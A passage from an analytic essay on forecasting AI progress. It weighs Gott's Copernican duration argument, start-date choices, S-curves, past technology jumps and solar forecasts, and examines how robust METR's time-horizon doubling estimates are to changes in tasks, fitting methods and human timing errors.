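The argument also applies to any change in the trend's shape, so the 22% includes both speeding up and leveling off. The argument gives no basis for dividing that figure between the two.

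### Gott's argument and the dogs

The formula goes back to *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Copernicus argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and Gott assumed that an observer has no special place in time either. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, the chance that no more than a fraction *X* of that life has passed is *X*. If no more than that fraction has passed and its age is *t*, it has at least (1/*X* − 1)*t* years left. Setting this minimum equal to *s* and solving for *X* gives *t*/(*t* + *s*), the formula above.

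Gott usually gave a 95% interval for how much longer something will last, running from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times its present age. For a seven-year-old AI trend, the interval runs from about two months to 273 years.

The physicist Carlton Caves accepts the geometry and rejects the use that Gott makes of it. The derivation holds for something whose age you don't know, as Caves (2008) explains in *Predicting future duration from present age*. Once you know the age, the chance of *s* more years depends on how long things of that kind usually last:

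$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ more years} \mid \text{age } t) = \frac{\Pi(t+s)}{\Pi(t)}$$

Π(*t*) is the proportion that reach age *t*. This matches Gott's rule only when Π is proportional to 1/*t*, a distribution with no typical lifespan. Caves concludes that the rule is the best one available when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, but a bad one otherwise.

Dogs have a typical lifespan. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department and picked the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it wouldn't live that long, at two to one in Gott's favour, but Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

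In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports that the 95% interval was right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. This result is consistent with the dog example. A group sampled at a random moment includes newcomers and veterans in about the proportions that the derivation requires, so the interval works across the group, but that doesn't help someone bet on a particular twelve-year-old dog.

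Like the twelve-year-old dog, an AI trend has a known age, but its lifespan is much harder to guess. Alexander offers the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance" and prefers a model of the causes where one exists. Forecasters aren't wholly ignorant about AI, since they know a good deal about what data centres cost. They also tend to notice a trend only after it has run for a while, later in its life than a visitor arriving at a random time would, so the rule overstates the time left.

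### The choice of start date

Alexander concedes that people choose 2019 "sort of arbitrarily". *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a companion essay on Astral Codex Ten, lists landmark discoveries on the way to today's language models, and each discovery could be a starting point.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1967, multi-layer neural networks | 59 years | 3% |
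| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% |
| 2017, the transformer, the design behind current language models | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% |
| 2022, chatbots trained on human feedback | 4 years | 33% |
| 2024, models that reason at length before answering | 2 years | 50% |

These dates mark the start of different trends. METR's trend line begins with GPT-2 in 2019, so the trend is seven years old if its slope has been constant. If the slope steepened in 2024, the present slope is two years old and, under the rule, has only an even chance of lasting until 2028. The argument therefore supports the claim that AI will keep improving much more strongly than it supports the particular doubling time a forecaster needs.

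### Successive S-curves

A stronger reason to expect a long trend to continue is that it need not depend on one technology. Each technology may follow an S-curve and level off, while a new one takes over in time to keep the overall trend going. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, gives the example of computers. A million vacuum tubes could not physically fit into a square inch, but engineers got past that limit by inventing the transistor. An analyst who studied only vacuum tubes would have underestimated how far computers could improve.

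Even if researchers keep finding new methods, as they always have, they may not find them soon enough to sustain the trend. Suppose each generation of AI methods multiplies time horizons by 32, or five doublings, before it runs out. To keep a seven-month doubling time, a new generation has to take over every 35 months. If one arrives a year late, progress stalls for a year and then resumes at the same rate, a year behind the original trend. If every generation arrives a year after the previous one runs out, the average doubling time rises from 7 months to 9.4.

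Aircraft speed records rose for decades and then stopped, and no new growth curve followed. In the records from 1903 to 1976 that AI Impacts compiled for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), speed rose by about 16 mph a year until 1956. That year the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, set a record 19 years ahead of the trend. Records then rose by 129 mph a year until they stopped at about 2,200 mph in 1976. A forecaster who extended the steeper line from 1976 would have expected about 8,600 mph by 2026.

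Alexander attributes the halt to the limits of the last engine type and to a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything faster. Engineers and economists could have identified these causes, but the speed records, which had been rising faster than ever, gave no sign of them.

### Slowdowns that forecasters called too early

It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and expect growth to stop when it continues. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a yearly outlook that includes solar power, and the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has plotted its successive projections against actual installations. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency's main scenario held annual installations constant at their current level. In each new edition, the agency raised the starting point to match the latest data, then projected another flat line. In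 the 2018 edition, it even expected annual demand to decline steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

Installers added 664 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2025, according to a count by the trade body SolarPower Europe, reported in GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*. The growth rates in the same article imply about 244 GW in 2022. A journal study of every outlook the agency published from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine also covered, found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but its projections of solar growth were far too low.

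Alexander also cites the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. UN forecasters kept predicting that the decline would level off, but it continued at the same pace. The top example on his list is an S-curve that a Wharton team fitted to METR's data in early 2026, shortly before a new model exceeded it.

But solar deployment has since slowed. SolarPower Europe's figures show yearly additions growing by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, although Alexander wrote in May 2026 that deployment grows at the same rate every year. In November, Øvrebø (2026) reported in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA expected 547 GW of new capacity in 2026, 14% less than the 634 GW it counted for 2025. The agency expects only 632 GW of additions in 2030. Total capacity is still rising, but yearly additions no longer follow their earlier trend.

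In December 2025, the research firm BloombergNEF forecast 649 GW of new solar installations for 2026, the first decline in records going back to 2000, as Energy Connects reported in *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025). Under Lindy's law, that 25-year run without a decline would have had about a 4% chance of ending within a year. BloombergNEF expected the decline because of saturated markets and policy shifts in China and the United States. The fall was steeper than it predicted, and its latest forecast is 556 GW. China had forced solar producers to sell on the open market at far lower prices, and BloombergNEF now expects Chinese installations to drop by 37%.

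The IEA's flat lines and BloombergNEF's forecast both predicted a slowdown. BloombergNEF's was more useful because it specified what would change and when, whereas an unexplained prediction of levelling off will eventually come true if it is repeated every year. None of these cases shows how often early predictions of a slowdown fail, because Alexander chose them as memorable failures. Farmer and Lafond's backtests, which found little slowing within eleven years, are fairer evidence, although they are biased towards technologies that kept improving.

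### What could change the slope in AI

Growth in spending is the cause with the clearest limit. Carlini estimates that the most expensive training run cost a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions in 2024. If the cost kept growing a thousandfold every five years, it would reach tens of billions by 2029 and tens of trillions by 2034, which is about the annual output of the US economy. The growth has to slow well before then. This limit gives forecasters the kind of time scale that Caves thinks they should look for before resorting to Gott's rule.

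Slower spending growth would slow progress but not by itself stop it, because chips are also getting cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Spending growth probably contributes a lot to the trend, though. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, faster than cheaper chips alone could explain.

Investors can also lose interest long before they run out of money. Carlini's example is NASA, whose share of the US federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. Anyone extrapolating that trend would have expected bases on the Moon. Instead, the share halved within the next five years and never recovered. Moon landings earned nothing directly, so they depended on taxpayers' willingness to keep funding them. AI companies sell a product, which makes a similar collapse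 less likely, but their spending still depends on investors expecting more growth.

Data could run short too, and a new training method might turn out to give a one-time gain. Carlini wondered in March 2025 whether reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, was "just a one-off trick". A one-time gain can look like a faster long-term trend while it lasts. Suppose horizons keep doubling every seven months, as before, and a new method adds a further factor of 8, spread over two years. During those two years, horizons would double every 3.7 months. A forecaster who extends that pace for three more years, after the gain has run out, would overshoot by a factor of about 23.

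Carlini also saw OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a possible sign of a plateau because it scored only slightly better than GPT-4. Less than a year later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 18 times as long as o1's. The possible limits listed are still plausible, but a disappointing model is weak evidence that AI has reached one of them.

The main reason to expect a steeper slope is that AI can help build better AI. Carlini compares this with chip-making, where each generation of computers helps engineers design the next. AI can do this without rewriting its own code. DeepSeek, for example, made its reasoning model r1 by having an earlier model attempt hard problems and training it on the attempts that worked. Carlini thought very fast self-improvement was somewhat unlikely, and would be even less likely if nobody had shown within a year or two how to train new models on the outputs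 of current ones.

Sarma and colleagues note that in February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". They call the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed suggests that the effect of this automation is already large enough to matter. The trend would stay on a straight line over the next few years only if this speedup balanced the slowdown from limits on money and data.

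### Jumps in past technologies

These reasons all concern the slope of a trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in level to learn how likely AI is to make one. It gathered suggested examples of abrupt progress, such as the cotton gin and the atomic bomb, and found historical data on related measures. At each data point, the researchers judged the trend so far and calculated how many years early the new value had come. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, so it came 95 years early.

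AI Impacts counted a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large. It called a jump robust if the researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to lie well outside it.

| Kind of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| Robust, 10 years or more | 20 | 16 |
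| Robust, 100 years or more | 14 | 12 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that account for all 14 large, robust jumps in its data. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and a superconductor that worked at over 90 kelvin. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps made up 14% of all the progress in the data.

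Those frequencies are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. An informal check on 50 technologies, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 with big discontinuities. Its author guessed that about four (8%) would count as large and robust, compared with AI Impacts' 32%, and thought even 8% might be too high.

The study is harder to apply to AI than its purpose suggests, because it measures jumps in years of previous progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and since ships had been growing slowly, AI Impacts scored it as roughly 400 years early. A fivefold jump in METR's time horizon would be 16 months early. To qualify as even a moderate jump, which is ten years, a new model would need a horizon about 145,000 times the trend value. The two AI measures in the study, chess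 ratings and errors in image recognition, contained no jump that large, but a very disruptive advance in AI could also be a jump of less than ten years.

Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve assumed for the trend. The Royal Navy's largest ships made 17 jumps across two measures of size if the expected growth was linear or exponential, but none if it was hyperbolic, meaning that it accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic curve.

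The finding on slopes may matter more for AI. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. After the printing press, for example, the doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a model far above the trend line is a reason to suspect that the slope has changed, and a forecaster who treats it as an outlier will react too slowly.

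Some jumps happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes steadily improved in speed and range for years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could fly that far. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Forecasters could have seen this jump coming if they had tracked the range of aircraft as well as Atlantic crossing times.

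### Forecasters who don't rely on the line

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks that most of AI's future value lies behind thresholds of this kind. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but there is no trend to extend for tasks it can't do at all. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do. It doesn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, the abilities that stood out by 2025.

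Erdil starts instead from the human brain, which proves that a system with certain resources can do the tasks. Erdil estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which adds up to 10²⁴ operations of training over the billion seconds or so until age 30. Computers can already match both figures, and on most tasks they can match the data a person learns from. They still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found the brain's algorithm, and Erdil takes 10⁴⁵ operations as an upper limit on the search.

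AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total. Erdil spreads the probability of reaching human-level AI evenly, on a log scale, between that total and 10⁴⁵ operations. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a chance of up to 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true probability is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

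Erdil's method covers tasks that METR's trend line can't, but its numbers are uncertain. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and that nobody has shown that matching it produces general intelligence. The method also still relies on extrapolation, though it extrapolates computing power, whose growth has causes that are easier to see than those of capability growth. The thousandfold growth by 2030 is a projected trend, and with only tenfold growth the 20% figure would fall to about 7%.

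Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher writing shortly before joining Anthropic, leaves open whether the trend will continue or end. Carlini would not be surprised if, within three to five years, language models did most economically useful mental work better than human experts, or if they had only become cheaper and somewhat better. Something in between seems more likely, but both extremes deserve to be taken seriously.

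One reason to think AI capabilities could keep growing is that nobody has found a limit comparable to the physics that stops a tower or a balloon from reaching the Moon. Language models have also done several things that people said they never could. Carlini underestimated them too, dismissing them as toys until about 2021. But growth over many orders of magnitude usually runs into some unforeseen obstacle, and Carlini still expects one, though he can't say what it is.

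A range this wide fairly describes the evidence, but it is hard to use because it comes without probabilities. A planner would act very differently if the fast extreme had a 5% chance than if it had a 30% chance.

In their review, Sarma and colleagues object that extrapolation "cannot predict discontinuities (breakthroughs or plateaus)". This is true of a forecast drawn as a single line, and of the timing of any particular breakthrough. It is less true of a forecast with an uncertainty band, because the random-walk formula allows for permanent shocks at unknown times, and a forecaster can add a small probability of a larger one. Sarma and colleagues also credit extrapolation with resting on observable data, and note that several independent trends can be checked against one another.

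### When declining to extrapolate means forecasting no change

People who distrust a rising trend often end up forecasting a flat one. The IEA's solar scenario is the clearest example. Holding installations constant may have felt cautious, but it was a specific prediction and a bad one. Erdil finds the same tendency in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu takes the 20% of work that language models could affect, assumes that automating 23% of it would be profitable, and applies a cost saving of about 15%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that only gets better at the same tasks, but as a ten-year forecast it assumes that AI will learn to do almost nothing new.

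Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI will never reach some worrying level. They should, he says, either present a model of what drives progress or explain why an unexplained trend should stop sooner than Lindy's law suggests. Carlini is less sure who bears the burden, but suspects that after six orders of magnitude of steady scaling it may fall on the doubter. Alexander's demand is fair to someone who predicts a plateau, but less fair to someone like Carlini, who leaves both outcomes open. It applies equally to a forecaster who names a date without saying what will keep the trend going until then.

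Assuming no change leads to large errors when a trend is this fast. If horizons keep doubling every seven months, a plan that treats today's horizon as fixed will be wrong by a factor of 11 after two years. Even Lindy's law, despite its faults, gives the trend a better than even chance of lasting that long.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments plan without settling on a date, by preparing for several scenarios and agreeing in advance on events that would force them to reassess, such as an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks without human help. This works if there is time to respond after the event. When preparation takes years, as it does for training inspectors or passing a law, officials have to start before the event, so they need some estimate of how soon it will come.

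## How far a projection moves when the data or the analysis change

Planners can use METR's trend line to estimate when AI will reach month-long tasks. METR's staff and outside analysts have tested how much that date depends on the choices behind it. They changed the tasks, refitted the success curves and questioned the human timings, all while assuming exponential growth. Most of these changes move the date by less than six months, but the choice of which years to fit can move it by almost a year and a half.

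### The 2025 projection

Kwa and colleagues used a three-level bootstrap to get their 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. METR's tasks come in families of up to twenty similar tasks. The researchers repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time picking families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. Ignoring the families would make the interval too narrow, because it would treat twenty close variants of a task as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

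A flaw in METR's method changes the slope only if it affects new models differently from old ones.

Month-long tasks are eight doublings away from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes. If each doubling takes 207 days, AI would reach them in June 2029. The ends of the interval for the doubling time give July 2028 and March 2030. Kwa and colleagues' simulation, which also varied the tasks and the timings, gave an 80% range about two years wide around a similar date. Their introduction gives a wider range, from mid-2028 to mid-2031. Because the simulation leaves out future changes in the trend and the gap between the tasks and real work, the range for the date should be at least two years wide.

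Kwa and colleagues also tried other task weightings and regression methods, and the slope barely moved. The horizon at 80% success doubled every 204 days, which looks like independent confirmation. Most of that agreement is built into the method, though. The 80% horizon comes from the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon:

$$h_{80} = h_{50}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the steepness *β* is the same for every model, the two horizons differ by a constant factor and must have the same doubling time. The match between 204 and 207 days therefore mainly shows that *β* hasn't drifted much. METR (2026) notes that because the curve has only two parameters, extra successes on very hard tasks flatten the whole curve and can lower a model's 80% horizon.

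### What new tasks did to the slope

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original estimates. METR dropped 15 of the 170 tasks, mostly because they were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on, and added 73 new ones. It also changed the definition or human completion time of 53 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
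|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent trend became about 20% faster when METR added new tasks, without any new models, partly because its time-horizon estimates for older models fell. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, rose from 289 minutes to 320. The new tasks add about three-quarters of a doubling to the growth between those two models, and GPT-4's lower estimate accounts for four-fifths of that.

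The trend over the full record kept its slope partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it couldn't easily rerun. GPT-4 is also near the middle of the data, where a point has little effect on the slope. Lowering GPT-4's estimate mostly makes the trend less straight, and METR found that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well.

The new figure of 131 days is barely inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211. That interval describes how much the estimate would vary if METR drew a completely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite were also in the old one. With so much overlap, the estimate should have moved less. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, as naturally happens when tasks are added without rigid selection criteria. A bootstrap can't account for this because it only resamples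 the existing tasks, so its intervals rest on the assumption that future tasks will resemble them.

METR also switched to different software for running the tests. On the old tasks, with only the software changed, GPT-4o's horizon fell by about a third, from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by about a third, from 122 minutes to 164. Some of this is chance variation between runs. On the new tasks, three models scored nearly the same with either software.

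The revision added long tasks to measure strong models better, and by METR's calculation it did. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of the original 14, and relied on estimates for the rest. Its intervals treat every task length as exact, so they leave out any error in these estimates, which now cover a larger share of the long tasks.

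### Which years to fit

METR's doubling times can be turned into dates. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is almost exactly five doublings short of a month of work. Starting there gives these dates for month-long tasks:

| Trend | Days per doubling | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All years, either suite | 196 | July 2028 |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 | February 2028 |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 | September 2027 |
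| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 | May 2027 |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 | February 2027 |

Changing the tasks moves the projected date by three to six months. On the new tasks, fitting the trend only to models since 2024 instead of to the full record moves it by 17 months.

There is a decent argument for the shorter window. Kwa and colleagues found that o3, released in April 2025, was so far above the long-run trend that chance was an unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.006). If growth has sped up, the older data points reflect a pace that no longer holds.

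But a short window gives a much noisier slope. For *n* models spread evenly over *L* years, with scatter *s* around the line, the standard error of the slope is roughly

$$\text{SE}(b) \approx \frac{s\sqrt{12}}{L\sqrt{n}}$$

Halving the window length *L* also halves the number of releases *n* if releases are evenly spaced, and the standard error then rises by a factor of 2.8. METR published intervals for its fits to data since 2023 but none for its fits to data since 2024.

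Estimates of the recent doubling time have varied. Kwa and colleagues got 143 days from 2024 models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, METR's fit to all models since 2024, on the same older tasks, gave 109 days. These figures cover slightly different periods and models, and in a short window one or two extra releases can change the estimate by a month.

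Other benchmarks also show exponential growth, but at different rates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, about half what their own tasks gave for 2024 models. They suspect that the annotators underestimated how long the easier problems take an outside contractor, which would make the early models' horizons too short and the trend too steep. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different benchmark, with human times estimated by a language model, and found a doubling time of about five months. These results make it less likely that exponential growth is an artifact of METR's tasks, but they are little help in deciding whether the doubling time is four months or seven.

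### Why saturation widens the intervals

The newest models should be the best guide to the current pace, but their horizons are the hardest to measure. METR finds a horizon by locating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For a success curve of known steepness, the amount of information that one run gives about the log of the horizon is

$$I = \beta^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

where *p* is the model's chance of success. This is largest when *p* is one half. A task that the model passes 95% of the time gives only a fifth as much information, and one that it passes 99% of the time gives a twenty-fifth. When a model can do nearly everything in the suite, most of its runs say very little about where its limit is.

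METR also has to estimate the steepness, *β*, which adds to the uncertainty in the horizon. For example, a model with a 10-hour horizon and *β* = 0.7 and a model with a 30-hour horizon and *β* = 0.42 would have similar success rates on tasks between 15 minutes and 4 hours, never differing by more than about five percentage points. At 16 hours, the rates would differ by 15 points. METR would need long tasks to tell these two models apart, and its suite had few of them and none over 30 hours.

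This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is so lopsided. The central estimate of 12 hours is 2.3 times the lower end, but the upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate. The tasks added in January had brought Opus 4.5's upper end down to 2.3 times its estimate, but the problem returned with Opus 4.6, which Cotra notes came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, or 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) therefore concluded that the suite needed much longer tasks.

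The suite had too few tasks at some lengths even before it was close to saturation. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, METR had just 14 tasks in that range. Because the tasks' topics were public, a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the preceding six years and on other datasets. That is a good defence of the long-run slope, but it doesn't help show whether progress sped up in 2025, because that depends on the models whose scores rest on those 14 tasks.

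### How the shape of the success curve matters

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its time-horizon estimates depend on the analysis. The note focuses on Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, because modelling assumptions matter most where few long tasks constrain the fit.

The standard method fits a logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. A failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 points, ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. The fitting procedure reduces this penalty by making the curve shallower. At the other end, no tasks are long enough to keep the curve low, so the shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the estimated horizon.

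To see how large the effect was, METR counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success and fitted the curve again. Although this change could only improve the model's results, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, the headline measure, fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

METR then tried about ten other ways to fit the data, including curves that allow for careless mistakes and simple rolling averages. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. The horizons of other models generally varied less. To compare the methods, METR hid each family of tasks in turn and predicted the results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model gave the best predictions.

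Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that result on a larger set of measures and then improved on it. They kept a common steepness but let the relation between human time and AI difficulty follow a curve, using the same curve for every AI system. METR had tried flexible curves without success, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest this was probably because it fitted a separate curve for each system. Their estimates changed most where human time predicts difficulty poorly. They did not dispute the exponential growth.

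A mistake in METR's code had a similar effect to the logistic curve's problem with easy tasks. Until March 2026 the code included a penalty on steep curves, a common technique called regularization, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which made the trend across models too steep. The effect on the trend was small, because a 20% overstatement of the newest horizons is a third of a doubling, and there are about fourteen doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6. Correcting the mistake would lengthen the long-run doubling time by roughly 2%, or 4% for a trend that starts with GPT-4.

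Modelling the difficulty of individual tasks has a much larger effect on levels. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they are calculated for a task of typical difficulty for its length, and unusually hard tasks lower a model's reliability more than unusually easy ones raise it. It finds that correcting the error moves forecasts by no more than about a year. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which take about a year if horizons double every three and a half months, but nearly two years at the older pace of seven months.

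Leaving out the public tasks also matters mainly for one model. About 15% of the suite is public, so developers could have trained on those tasks. For most models, removing them changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning problems among the suite's 228 tasks. On one of the five, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 succeeded on every one. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is very good at optimisation problems.

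### Errors in the human times

Every horizon also depends on how long METR thinks its tasks take people. METR compared repeated attempts at the same task and found that 80% of individual timings were within a factor of about three of the true length. Where it had both an estimate and timings, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

Random errors of this size inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Many of the tasks with the longest labels have them because someone overestimated how long the task takes. These tasks are therefore probably shorter than labelled, and a model that completes them gets too much credit.

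As a quick check, METR capped every task at eight hours. Recent 50% horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, so a few implausibly long labels aren't responsible for the high scores. METR then tried SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), in which the analyst adds extra noise to the task lengths, records how the horizons change, and extrapolates backwards to guess what they would be with no noise. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and to 5 hours 20 minutes when METR also left out the public tasks. SIMEX is itself a shaky extrapolation outside the data. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled.

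In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through to the doubling time. The doubling time changed little, and the intervals around individual horizons became 14% wider. That increase is modest, probably because the choice of tasks already makes the intervals wide.

The same reanalysis found an error that makes METR's horizons too short. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and ignores those who failed. If only the fastest two of four people finish a task, their average understates how long it would take a typical professional. Taking failures into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's correction for noise would instead lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%. If both corrections are right, they roughly cancel for that model, though nobody has applied them together.

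### How far could these errors change the date?

A rough calculation shows how much the corrections could change the projection if they affected only the newest model. It uses a line through just two points, GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026. Task length doubles 7.7 times between them, or once every 138 days, and the line reaches month-long tasks in July 2027.

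If we lower the 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, which is close to the lowest of METR's adjusted estimates, and keep GPT-4's value the same, the doubling time becomes 163 days. The line then reaches month-long tasks in April 2028, nine months later than before. About five of those months come from the lower starting point and four from the slower growth. A line fitted to many models would move less, since one model would have less effect on its slope.

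The bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test might instead make the projected date earlier. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, growth has been faster than its chart shows. Suppose those people worked twice as fast as the people who attempted the easy tasks. If the slower group had attempted the hard tasks too, those tasks would have taken twice as long, and the newest models' horizons would also be twice as long. That adds one doubling to the 7.7 and shortens the doubling time from 138 days to 122.

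A nine-month delay matters to someone planning for 2027. But only the harshest corrections, applied to a single model, produce a delay that long, and choosing a different starting year moves the projection about twice as far.

### The November 2026 update

The original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of about 110 days and include robustness checks. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at that rate would put month-long tasks in May 2027.

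This figure is about half of the 207 days in the original paper, but most of the difference was already visible in January, when fits to data since 2024 gave 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. Newsroom America reports that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which is close to the fit to data since 2023, but the paper's headline figure was seven months. Readers who compare "the METR doubling time" across news stories can easily mistake a change of fitting window for a change in the rate of progress.

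The longer tasks should ease the saturation problem, because strong models can still fail them. But they make human completion times harder to measure. Timing several professionals on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive, so more of the times have to be estimated. In METR's earlier suite, a typical estimate could be off by a factor of four in either direction. An error of that size in *all* of the longest tasks would shift the newest horizons by two doublings, which is more than seven months of progress at the new pace.

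The update also separates tasks that a program can check from tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on the latter. Its doubling time should therefore not be read as a rate for AI research as a whole. The update's title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure", which the past year's evidence supports. Between the first paper and this update, METR changed the tasks, the software, the fitting code and the range of task lengths. Each change was reasonable, but together they make it harder to tell how much of the drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is due to faster progress.

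### Converting an index into weeks of work

Ho and colleagues made a similar projection in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They extended their capability scale, the basis of the ECI, to October 2028 at 0.55 units a year (interval 0.45 to 0.67), then converted the result into a METR time horizon of 17 weeks (range 2.6 to 30 weeks).

The first interval looks much tighter than the second. Over three years, growth of 0.55 units a year adds 1.65 units, and the interval runs from 1.35 to 2.01, about a fifth either way. The range for the horizon extends a factor of 6.5 below the central figure and 1.8 above it. Since capability tracks the logarithm of the horizon, the conversion has the form

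$$\log H = c + k\,C$$

where *C* is capability and *H* is the horizon. Taking the exponential turns an error that *adds* to capability into one that *multiplies* the horizon. The forecaster also has to estimate *k*, the exchange rate between the two scales, from models that have both a capability score and a measured horizon. If the errors are independent, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\log H) \approx k^2\,\text{Var}(C) + (C-\bar C)^2\,\text{Var}(k) + s^2$$

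Here *C̄* is the average capability of those models, and *s* is the scatter of individual models around the conversion line. The middle term grows with distance from the data, as the width of a prediction band does.

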